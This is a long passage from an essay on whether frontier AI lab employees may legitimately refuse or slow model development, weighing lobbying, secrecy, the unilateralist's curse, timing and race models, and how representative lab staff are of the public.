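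### Lobbying and secrecy

The first evidence for obstruction is the industry's political spending. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light national regulation in place of stricter state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs to influence state elections.

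OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, and that Brockman and his wife support Leading the Future in a personal capacity. The company says it neither directs the group nor sees how it operates. That may well be accurate, but the distinction probably won't do much to reassure a legislator considering a bill that OpenAI dislikes.

Bores has also accused OpenAI of lobbying against the kind of oversight it praises in public. According to Axios, he pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company has supported SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the independent audits under discussion in Massachusetts, though it would prefer a federal requirement with one standard for auditors and for handling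 secrets. He also endorses four more California bills and admits that OpenAI had not supported some of them before the recent jump in capabilities.

Both accounts could be true. A company can support audits in principle while its lobbyists try to weaken the audit requirement in a particular bill, and it can change its mind. Outsiders would need to see the letters and proposed amendments to know whether either happened here. Lehane does concede the larger point that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks.

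Lobbying alone does not make a public decision invalid. If every decision that companies had tried to influence were void, very few valid ones would be left. Employees who petition Congress are lobbying too, and some company money supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour regulation. Some critics distrust the pro-regulation side as well. The journalist Brian Merchant argues in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that stories about all-powerful AI leave Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Sacks called Amodei's plea for a slower pace an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies from newer rivals.

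Secrecy is a better reason than lobbying to call a process obstructed. Legislators who have the facts can say no to a lobbyist, but they can't weigh evidence they have never seen, such as the METR findings that Anthropic kept from a British parliamentary committee. The FRONTIER Act might not do much to help employees reveal such evidence, because it gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules.

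Disclosure, though, is a more natural remedy for secrecy than a slower pace. Engineers who think their employer is keeping the public from deciding could refuse to start the next training run until the company shows the evidence to a congressional committee or stops lobbying against audits. The company could meet either demand quickly. Congress would then be better able to choose a pace, including a fast one.

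### The interim argument

Employees can accept that the public should decide the pace of AI development and still argue that someone has to keep that choice open in the meantime. According to this interim argument, a technology that may soon be impossible to control should not race ahead merely because legislators haven't acted yet, so the people able to hold it back may do so until the public decides.

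English law has long allowed something like this. In an 1874 case, a horse arrived at a railway station and nobody came to collect it, so the railway company put it in a stable. The court made the owner pay the bill, though he had never asked for this. The company had reason to act because the horse needed care and the owner wasn't there. But the company could not have kept the horse once the owner turned up, or sold it because it thought someone else would treat the horse better.

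The same limits apply to employees who hold back a model, and they give the interim argument four conditions.

- Act openly. Staff should publish what they are refusing, why, and what would make them stop. A public body can't take over a decision that it doesn't know anyone has made.
- Restrain no more than needed. If the worry is that AI agents will speed up AI research, staff may refuse to build those agents but have no reason to hold up a better translation tool.
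- Keep the choice reversible. Postponing a training run leaves the chips, code and data in place, so a legislature that wants the model can still have it later. Deleting the code does not.
- Hand the choice over once a public body is able and willing to decide, and accept the answer even if it is to go faster.

The last condition is the hardest to keep, because the employees would be judging whether the public was ready. People who hold power temporarily often decide that it is too early to give it up. The best protection is to set in advance when a refusal will end. Staff could follow the FRONTIER Act's timetable and let a refusal lapse after 90 days, or sooner if either chamber of Congress votes on the matter. If Congress passed that act, employees could also take their evidence to the secretary of commerce and leave the decision there. If the secretary reviewed the evidence properly and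 let the model go ahead, the interim argument would no longer apply to that model.

Supporters of delay also need to explain why labs should wait, rather than continue, until the public decides. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases could just as well propose continuing. The usual answer is that a model can still be built after a delay, while one that has spread or escaped can't be recalled. That is true, but if a delay let China take a lasting lead, as Bessent fears, a later Congress could not undo that either. Short delays are therefore much easier to defend than long ones, and a delay by one lab is easier to defend than a delay by every lab in the country.

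### A petition and a refusal

A petition such as Pacing the Frontier meets the four conditions almost automatically, because it leaves every decision with whoever already held it. Some employees have since gone further and still met these conditions. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban what their industry is racing to develop. They were asking elected representatives to make the decision, so it would be unreasonable to say that they made it themselves.

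A collective refusal needs to be justified. Suppose 300 engineers at one lab announce that they will not start its next large training run for up to 90 days, or until independent testers have checked whether the company can monitor the resulting model. They keep running and securing the models customers already use. They publish their reasons, offer the confidential evidence to the relevant congressional committees, and promise to return to work if Congress votes to let such runs proceed.

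The interim argument would probably support that refusal while Congress remains undecided. Even so, the company might lose its lead during the 90 days, and nobody could restore it. If the engineers refused "until AI is safe", their refusal would be much harder to defend, because it would have no set end and they would decide for themselves when AI was safe.

The most likely outcome is also an awkward one, that 90 days pass and Congress does nothing. The engineers could renew their refusal, as the secretary of commerce could renew an order under the FRONTIER Act. But if they renewed it every time, they would be setting the pace of development while calling their refusal temporary. It seems fairer to give them one chance to put the matter before the public. A second refusal would then need new evidence of danger, not just the same disappointment with Congress, though any of them would still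 be free to resign.

### When an elected government knowingly chooses speed

Suppose Congress does everything the employees asked. It holds hearings, reads METR's full findings and listens to the most worried researchers. It then passes a law, which the president signs, stating that American labs should automate AI research as soon as they can, because the danger of falling behind China is greater than the danger of losing control. The interim argument no longer applies, because the public has decided, but the engineers still refuse to do the work.

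The government has a strong case, because everyone in a democracy loses some votes and the system works only if the losers go along with the result. The engineers got a hearing and lost. If they can still stop the policy, they can treat the vote as mere advice, and so can the next group with rare skills and a worse cause.

On the other side, a vote to build something does not oblige any particular person to build it. If Congress decides to build more prisons, an architect may still decline to design them. The government can offer higher pay, train new people or hire the many engineers who agree with its policy. A government that punished staff for declining, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic, would be claiming a right to their labour as well as the right to set policy. The engineers can add that most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections, though foreigners waiting for a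 cure have no vote on the engineers' refusal either.

American scientists have refused to work on an elected government's project before. After President Reagan announced the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, he was re-elected by a landslide and Congress funded the research. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers, including more than half of the professors in the top twenty physics departments, had pledged neither to seek nor to accept money for it. They also hoped to discredit the programme. But the government was still free to hire other people, and it did. Congress went on voting billions of dollars for the research, so the pledge does not seem to have taken the decision away from voters.

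If the engineers wanted to defeat the policy, they might instead pressure willing colleagues to stay away, destroy the notes that a successor would need, or organise a pledge across every lab so that nobody was left to hire. One test is whether they would be satisfied if the work went ahead just as well without them. People who only wanted no part in it would be, but people who wanted to defeat the policy would think they had failed and look for something stronger. Anyone trying to defeat the policy is resisting a democratic decision and needs a justification, such as the belief that no majority may risk everyone's life. That belief could be correct, but anyone frightened enough can hold it, so democracies are reluctant to accept it as an excuse.

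The test of motive is not enough, because some of these engineers would be very hard to replace. If only a few hundred people can run the largest training jobs, the policy fails when they stop working, whatever they intended. They could reduce the problem by giving several months' notice, writing down what they know and training anyone who wants to take over. Many would find the training absurd, since they would be teaching other people to do what they think might kill everyone. An engineer who declines to teach is still only refusing to work, but that distinction would matter little to a government whose policy had failed as a result.

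## Does restraint by a few impose their judgement on everyone?

Engineers who are very hard to replace can end a project by refusing to work on it, and everyone else has to live with their decision. Critics call this unilateralism, which means acting alone on a matter that affects many people when others who are equally well placed to judge disagree. Even if everyone involved is sensible and wants what is best for the world, letting any one of them act alone leads to too many mistakes.

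### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to show that when any one of several people can take an action, the person who thinks most highly of it decides whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its value. The winner of an auction tends to pay too much for the same reason.

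Suppose five labs could each build a model that would make the world worse, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates that value honestly, but with an independent random error that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lab builds the model if its estimate is above zero. This happens about 16 percent of the time, because the lab has to overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation.

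Each lab is therefore right about 84 percent of the time, but the chance that all five are right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent. That leaves about a 58 percent chance that at least one of them builds the harmful model. With twenty labs, it would be about 97 percent. Adding judges makes a majority more reliable, by Condorcet's jury theorem, but it also pushes the most extreme judgement further out.

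Real people seem to make this mistake too. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants could impose a risky event on a group with a shared goal but different information. They usually imposed it too often, because they acted on their own information even when others might have known more. They did this less when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a disaster. A small team that could halt a major project would be in roughly that position, so it might be more cautious than the simple model implies.

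### One lab can race, but one lab can't stop the race

The curse also applies to people who can block something. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support. Suppose a lab needs all five of its teams to build its next model, and the model would do more good than harm, with a value of +1. If each team refuses to work whenever its own estimate of that value is negative, the chance that at least one team wrongly stops the model is again 58 percent.

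Across the whole industry, though, any one of five equally capable labs can release a dangerous model, while the world goes without a useful model only if all five decline to build it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly decline is about 1 in 10,000. So the unilateralist's curse leads to too much speed where rivals can replace one another, and to too much restraint mainly inside a company or in an industry that depends on a single team.

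This makes the charge of unilateralism stronger against a lab that races ahead than against employees who slow one lab down. When employees refuse to build a model, other labs can still build it. When a lab races ahead, people who think the model too dangerous can't remove the danger by declining to build it themselves. The charge against employees grows stronger as they become harder to replace, which also makes their refusal more effective.

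Joseph Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, but according to Bostrom and colleagues, he had earlier set off Britain's bomb project by acting alone. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Other physicists had made the same discovery, so it would stay secret only as long as all of them kept quiet.

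### When stopping takes a majority

The lab with five teams could agree to stop work only if at least three of them want to. A useful model would then be lost only if three or more teams wrongly wanted to stop. The chance of that is about 3 percent (about 2.8 percent for exactly three errors and 0.3 percent for four or five). The table compares this rule with two others. In its last column, the model is harmful, with a value of −1, so the mistake is to continue.

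| Who must agree to stop | Chance of stopping a useful model | Chance of continuing with a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 58% | 0.01% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five teams | 0.01% | 58% |

Broad participation considerably weakens the charge of unilateralism, because a refusal that most of a lab's technical staff support is much less likely to come from one group's unusual fears. But requiring unanimity would go too far, because the most optimistic team could then keep a dangerous project going.

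The 3 percent figure holds only if the teams' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when colleagues rely on the same tests. If half of the variance in each team's error came from a source common to all five, a majority would stop a useful model about 11 percent of the time. Shared errors also make extreme opinions rarer, so a single team is less likely to stop the work alone, and both effects narrow the gap between the two rules.

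Group pressure can have the same effect. In November 2023, 96 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. But an employee who hesitated could see that nearly everyone else was threatening to leave, and that there might soon be no company to work for. The last hundred signatures were therefore much weaker evidence about the board's decision than the first hundred.

Pressure can also reduce the number of signers. Many signers of Pacing the Frontier withheld their names, and other employees may have agreed with the statement but been afraid to sign. A secret ballot would deal with both kinds of pressure, particularly if staff wrote down their own estimates of the danger before discussing them.

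No ballot like this has shown that most lab staff want to slow down. A rough count by Andrew Trask, quoted by the blogger thezvi, put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's on the evening the statement appeared, or about 4 percent across the three. Trask used LinkedIn to estimate the workforces, which include many people who don't build models, and employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree. Still, employees who stopped work tomorrow could not cite these signatures as evidence that most of their colleagues agreed.

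### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. These people can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this is difficult for staff at rival companies with secrets to protect. Sharing may also not be enough, because people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

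People who can't consult the others can still take their judgement into account. Someone about to stop a project alone should ask why nobody else has stopped it. Their choice matters only if all the others have decided to carry on, and the others may have noticed something that person missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when good and bad projects are equally common and people's errors are as large as the usual differences between projects. If two people could each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, rather than more than zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

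*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar case. Fifteen scientists could each publish a risky paper, and each has a 75 percent chance of judging correctly whether publishing would be good. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody will almost certainly publish a harmful paper. If they take into account that the others could also publish, a scientist who favours publication should go ahead only about 15 percent of the time. The chance that a harmful paper is published then falls to about 43 percent, but the chance that a good one is never published rises to about 18 percent. A majority vote would get either case wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

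If people can hold a vote, it is much better than private caution. Private caution also relies on the others having been free to act. An engineer whose colleagues would lose their jobs for speaking up can't infer much from their silence.

The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. They might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote among everyone able to take the action. Biologists did something similar in 1974 when they paused some gene-splicing experiments until the Asilomar meeting could settle the rules.

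But it isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, that would exclude researchers who turned down jobs at frontier labs because they considered the work too dangerous. Millions of people who will live with the result might also object to a decision that three insiders reached by two votes to one. A larger electorate would address that objection, but it would probably know less about the models. A lab might also want to vote on a slowdown while intending to carry on whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to exclude such a participant.

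### Has acting alone mostly been good?

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that people already conform too much. It lists unilateralists whom most people now admire, such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Dissenters already risk losing their jobs, their friends and sometimes their liberty, so a rule against acting alone could suppress useful dissent.

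Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the unilateralists who turned out to be right and forget the others. They add that acting alone may have done good in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. If outsiders had been able to vote on Ellsberg's leak, many might have supported it.

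Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He thinks society can tolerate overconfident individuals in fields where later checks catch their mistakes. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs.

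Armstrong's argument counts most directly against a lab that releases a dangerous model and expects someone else to catch the problem. It also counts against employees who stop a lab on their own, because no institution exists to review their decision and restart the work. A commenter on the second forum post offers a sensible rule for both cases: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." An engineer who follows it would state an unpopular fear openly but seek wide agreement before using an irreplaceable position to halt a project.

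### Is slowing down the safer mistake?

Employees who want a slower pace can argue that an unnecessary delay is easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the unilateralist's curse is milder when others can undo an action. The curse doesn't disappear, because undoing an action takes effort, harm may come before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep reversing one another's decisions.

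Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The old and the gravely ill lose most from a delay, because they may not live to see the cure.

In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now therefore raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

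That model compares launching now with never launching, but employees who want a slower pace are usually asking for a delay. Bostrom also considers delays during which safety research gradually reduces the risk. He finds that launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, and that the best delay is typically a few years when the risk is higher. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it nearly useless. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

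Someone who accepted all this could still support engineers who refused to launch a finished system until others had tested it. That person would have less reason to support engineers who refused to train this year's model, unless the safety research done in the meantime was valuable enough to justify the delay.

There are good reasons not to accept all of Bostrom's argument. He deliberately counts only people who are already alive, and adding future generations would justify much longer delays. An average also hides who gains and who loses. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objects that counting people's own remaining years leaves out their wish for their children to live happily and for the world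 not to end. The reply there is that concern for one's children does favour waiting, but concern for one's parents favours speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's figures still show that delay can lead to deaths. About 15 million people die in 90 days. If AI could eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a refusal by staff everywhere postponed that by 90 days, more than 7 million people would die who might have lived. A 90-day refusal at one lab would lead to far fewer deaths because its rivals would keep working, but for the same reason it would also do less to prevent a catastrophe.

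### If a less careful developer takes the lead

A delay can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a careful lab would create superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of disaster, and its careless rival with a 10 percent chance. If the careful lab was certain to finish first, but its staff stop work and the rival carries on, the danger doubles. Suppose instead that the rival might stop too, and that both labs would then use the time to cut the risk to 3 percent. Stopping then reduces the danger only if the rival is more than about 71 percent likely to follow. If the two labs were equally likely to finish first, that threshold falls to about 36 percent. Employees who see themselves as the responsible ones may overestimate their lab's chance of winning, and so how much they protect people by staying in the race.

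One reason Anthropic gives for not promising to stop alone is that a careless developer could take the lead, but it acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's weaker promises as an excuse to weaken their own. If they do, Anthropic's response to the risk of careless rivals could increase that risk.

It is easier to understand why a lab won't slow down alone if its rivals' disasters would harm it too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which one developer's failure harms every player. Each developer fears coming second, and staying out wouldn't protect it from another's disaster, so it has less reason to wait. Racing can therefore be rational for each developer even when the collective result is terrible.

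*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that winning would be worth so much. It argues that AI creates several independent dangers, some of which remain after a lab has made its system obey. For example, people might prevent misuse of a powerful system for years and then fail, so even a careful winner would not have made the world permanently safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence is in a country's own interest, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. If those conditions hold, employees are not naive to say that restraint can spread.

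Whether a country can slow down alone also depends on the size of its lead. *America First*, an essay from mid-2026, says that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. But Axios reported in July that Chinese models with freely available weights were closing the gap. A lead of a few months would allow a delay of several weeks, but not several years.

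A developer that slows down alone could help its rivals be careful if it produced something they could use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If one country finds a way to align AI and shares it, others will probably adopt it. The United States once shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which made both countries safer. Employees who stopped building a new model to do safety research, and published the results, could better answer the charge that they had merely handed rivals the lead.

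### Who pays without a say

A lab that goes too fast could harm everyone, including people in countries without AI labs and children not yet born. Employees who slow it down for no good reason do the most harm to people who are already sick or old. Neither group gets a vote on the lab's decisions or in the engineers' strike ballot.

The people making the decision may also weigh these costs differently from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a few percent of risk could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. An executive who hopes to live for centuries might therefore choose a faster pace than the public would, without the public's consent. An engineer who cares mostly about future generations might also act without consent, by choosing a slower pace than a cancer patient would.

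Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out that a surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate, but not to refuse, as long as the patient can find another surgeon. By that standard, a lab that imposes a risk of extinction has more to justify than an engineer who won't help. But if the engineer's team is the only one that can do the work, the public is like a patient with no other surgeon, and the team owes it a much better reason than its own unease.

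## Are employees an unrepresentative or self-interested elite?

Critics who call lab employees an elite may mean that employees differ from the public in background, that they hold different views, or that they stand to profit from the decisions they want to influence. Each charge needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true without the others. For example, a lab's cook may have grown up like most people but now own shares worth millions.

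### Who works at the labs

Frontier labs employ few people relative to their effect on the world. In a July 2026 count from LinkedIn, which thezvi reproduces, Andrew Trask found 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, or about 26,000 in total. LinkedIn data is self-reported, but the Anthropic figure is close to the roughly 5,300 employees given in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026).

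Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, both very expensive cities where their staff can afford to live. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when a typical full-time American worker earned a little over $60,000.

Information about education and nationality is patchier. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. According to an unofficial list of 44 members of Meta's superintelligence team that circulated in 2025, half came from China and three-quarters had doctorates. Neither source covers a whole lab, but frontier research teams are probably far more educated and more international than the American electorate.

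Having staff from many countries slightly eases the problem that an American decision leaves out the rest of the world. Christian Ryan of Anthropic signed Pacing the Frontier with the comment that "as a foreign national" he saw a US-supported effort as existential. But an engineer who left Chengdu for California at 22 can't claim to speak for the people who stayed. Immigrants also risk more than citizens do by refusing work. Someone on the usual American visa for skilled workers generally has 60 days to find another employer after losing a job, so most of the people refusing might be citizens, even at a lab where citizens were a minority.

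Google's diversity reports showed that women made up about a third of its staff and roughly a quarter of its technical staff, but the company stopped publishing them in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have not regularly published such figures, so outsiders can only guess at the makeup of their staff.

A group's makeup matters because people overlook problems they don't have. For decades, car safety tests relied mainly on dummies modelled on the male body, and women were more likely than men to suffer serious injuries in comparable frontal crashes. This could happen without the engineers wishing women any harm. AI researchers who have never worried about paying rent could similarly misjudge how a sudden change in the job market would affect people who have.

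Still, being unlike the public doesn't by itself disqualify a group from deciding. Nearly every member of Congress has a university degree, many are millionaires, and only a little over a quarter are women. Congress has the authority to make laws because voters chose its members and can replace them. A citizens' assembly would look much more like the public than Congress or a lab does, but someone would still need to give it authority.

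### Who doesn't count as an employee

People who say "lab employees" usually mean researchers and engineers with permanent jobs, and leave out the contractors who write example answers, rate a model's replies and label harmful material so that the model learns to avoid it. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through an outsourcing company, took home less than $2 an hour. In 2025, more than 200 contract workers who rated answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs.

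These workers know things that engineers may not, including what a model produces before anyone has cleaned it up. But a company can easily replace them, so they have almost none of the bargaining power that makes the engineers' case difficult.

A refusal could also hurt contract annotators first. If engineers stopped a training run for 90 days, they might keep their salaries for some of that time and would keep the shares they already owned. An annotator paid by the task would earn nothing once the tasks ran out. An engineers' vote that ignored annotators would have much the same fault as an executive decision that ignored engineers, so employees who want to hold a ballot on a refusal should consult the annotators and perhaps set up a fund to cover their lost pay.

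The term "employee" is applied more loosely to senior people. Pacing the Frontier's launch-day list of "employees" includes Ben Buchanan, a consultant to Anthropic who had been an AI adviser in the Biden White House.

### Do they think like the public?

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. The other two options were "about right", chosen by 27 percent, and "too slow", chosen by 8 percent (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

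Other polls give similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent thought it too slow. Another 16 percent were not sure, which may be why fewer people called the pace about right than in the AP-NORC poll. A YouGov (2026) poll in late May and early June found that majorities in every age group and among Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

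No published survey appears to have put the same question to a representative sample of lab staff. The nearest large comparison is between the public and AI experts in general. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. The experts had written papers for or spoken at at least one of 21 AI conferences, and many worked at universities. Pew weighted the public sample to match the population, but the expert sample represents only those who replied.

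| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

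The public and the experts have very different hopes for AI. But about six in ten of the public, and 56 percent of the experts, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. So optimism about AI doesn't necessarily make people oppose regulating it.

The shortage of women in the field explains only a small part of the gap. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. If half had been women with the same views, the overall share of optimistic experts would have fallen from 56 percent to about 50 percent, still nearly three times the share among the public. Hiring more women might change what labs notice, but it would not bring their staff's views in line with the public's.

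In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, one question was what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. This suggests that researchers were more divided than the public, though the question differs from those in public polls and the answers predate the alarming events of 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found little agreement among 111 AI professionals about when to build artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers mostly favoured "eventually, but not soon", but fewer than twenty of the respondents worked in industry.

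Recent reporting suggests that lab staff have become more worried. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios. According to Parekh's summary of the article, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, and some questioned whether to train new ones. However, people who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand.

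The available evidence partly supports the charge that lab employees are unrepresentative. AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does, but the employees who want the option to slow down are closer to majority opinion than their colleagues who want to speed up.

### Why agreement isn't representation

Employees who want a slower pace could cite these polls and say they are only doing what most people want. Suppose a woman gives her neighbour's old sofa to charity while he is away, and he turns out to have wanted it gone. She guessed correctly, but he never asked her to, and he couldn't have stopped her if she had guessed wrong. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representing people means acting in their interests in a way that responds to them. Lab employees who agreed with the public in September could keep refusing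 to work in December even if the public had changed its mind.

"Too fast" can also mean different things. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The petition asked for tools to pace automated AI research, and limiting that research would do little to stop companies from putting existing AI into trucks. thezvi, who strongly supports the petition, wants to avoid interfering with autonomous vehicles. Theusch and the signers might all tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, yet want opposite things from the government.

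People who want caution also disagree about who should impose it. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Voters who chose the industry don't necessarily support a revolt by its engineers, though employees might take some comfort from its narrow lead.

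In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. That is a reason to doubt how well elected officials are representing the public, but it doesn't show that the public wants lab employees to decide instead.

The polls do help employees in a more limited way, by making it hard to portray people who want a slower pace as a fringe group imposing its fears on an unworried public. An employee who testifies to Congress can fairly say that most voters share the concern, which makes it harder for a legislator to justify ignoring both the testimony and the polls.

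### Do the signers speak for the workforce?

Employees would need separate evidence that they speak for their colleagues. By Trask's count, the signers of Pacing the Frontier made up only 9.8 percent of the workforce at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

The Google percentage is probably too high for DeepMind and far too high for Google as a whole. The total of 10,219 seems to cover DeepMind alone, but the signers include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security specialist in its cloud business. Google's parent company employs nearly 200,000 people, so the 199 Google signers Trask counted were about 0.1% of its workforce.

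However, thezvi points out that a much larger share of the most senior researchers signed than of the staff as a whole. The share would also be higher among people who build models. If half of Anthropic's employees did technical work and nearly all of its signers were among them, about 20 percent of the technical staff would have signed.

The signers don't represent the three labs evenly either. Anthropic had about a fifth of the labs' combined workforce in Trask's count but half of the signers. The claim that "AI lab employees want this" would therefore disproportionately reflect the views of Anthropic's employees, whose chief executive also signed.

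Under American labour law, a union normally needs signatures from at least 30 percent of a group of workers before the government will hold an election, and it must then win a majority of the votes cast to bargain for them all. None of the three workforces came near the 30 percent threshold. The signers may well have had many silent supporters, but a union organiser with signatures from 10 percent of workers would have to persuade more of them to sign before getting an election.

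Even the signatories had not agreed to slow anything down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories can speak for themselves, and several hundred experts who agree deserve attention. But they would need a secret ballot specifically on collective refusal to speak for the workforce about it.

### People who never joined, and people who left

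Even an employee ballot with full turnout would leave out people who rejected the work as too dangerous. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 people with the skills to work at a frontier lab, 4,000 think the work is too dangerous. If one in ten of those 4,000 and half of the other 6,000 take jobs at the labs, the labs will have 400 worried employees and 3,000 others. Worried people make up 40 percent of the pool but only 12 percent of the staff. If a quarter of the worried employees then resign, their share of the staff drops to 9 percent.

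Cautious employees do resign from AI labs, though nobody knows how often. In February 2026, Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* that some experts at leading companies were quitting in protest. Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori were on the July list of signers, and both had resigned by the end of October. They followed their consciences, but their resignations also removed two votes for caution from any later ballot.

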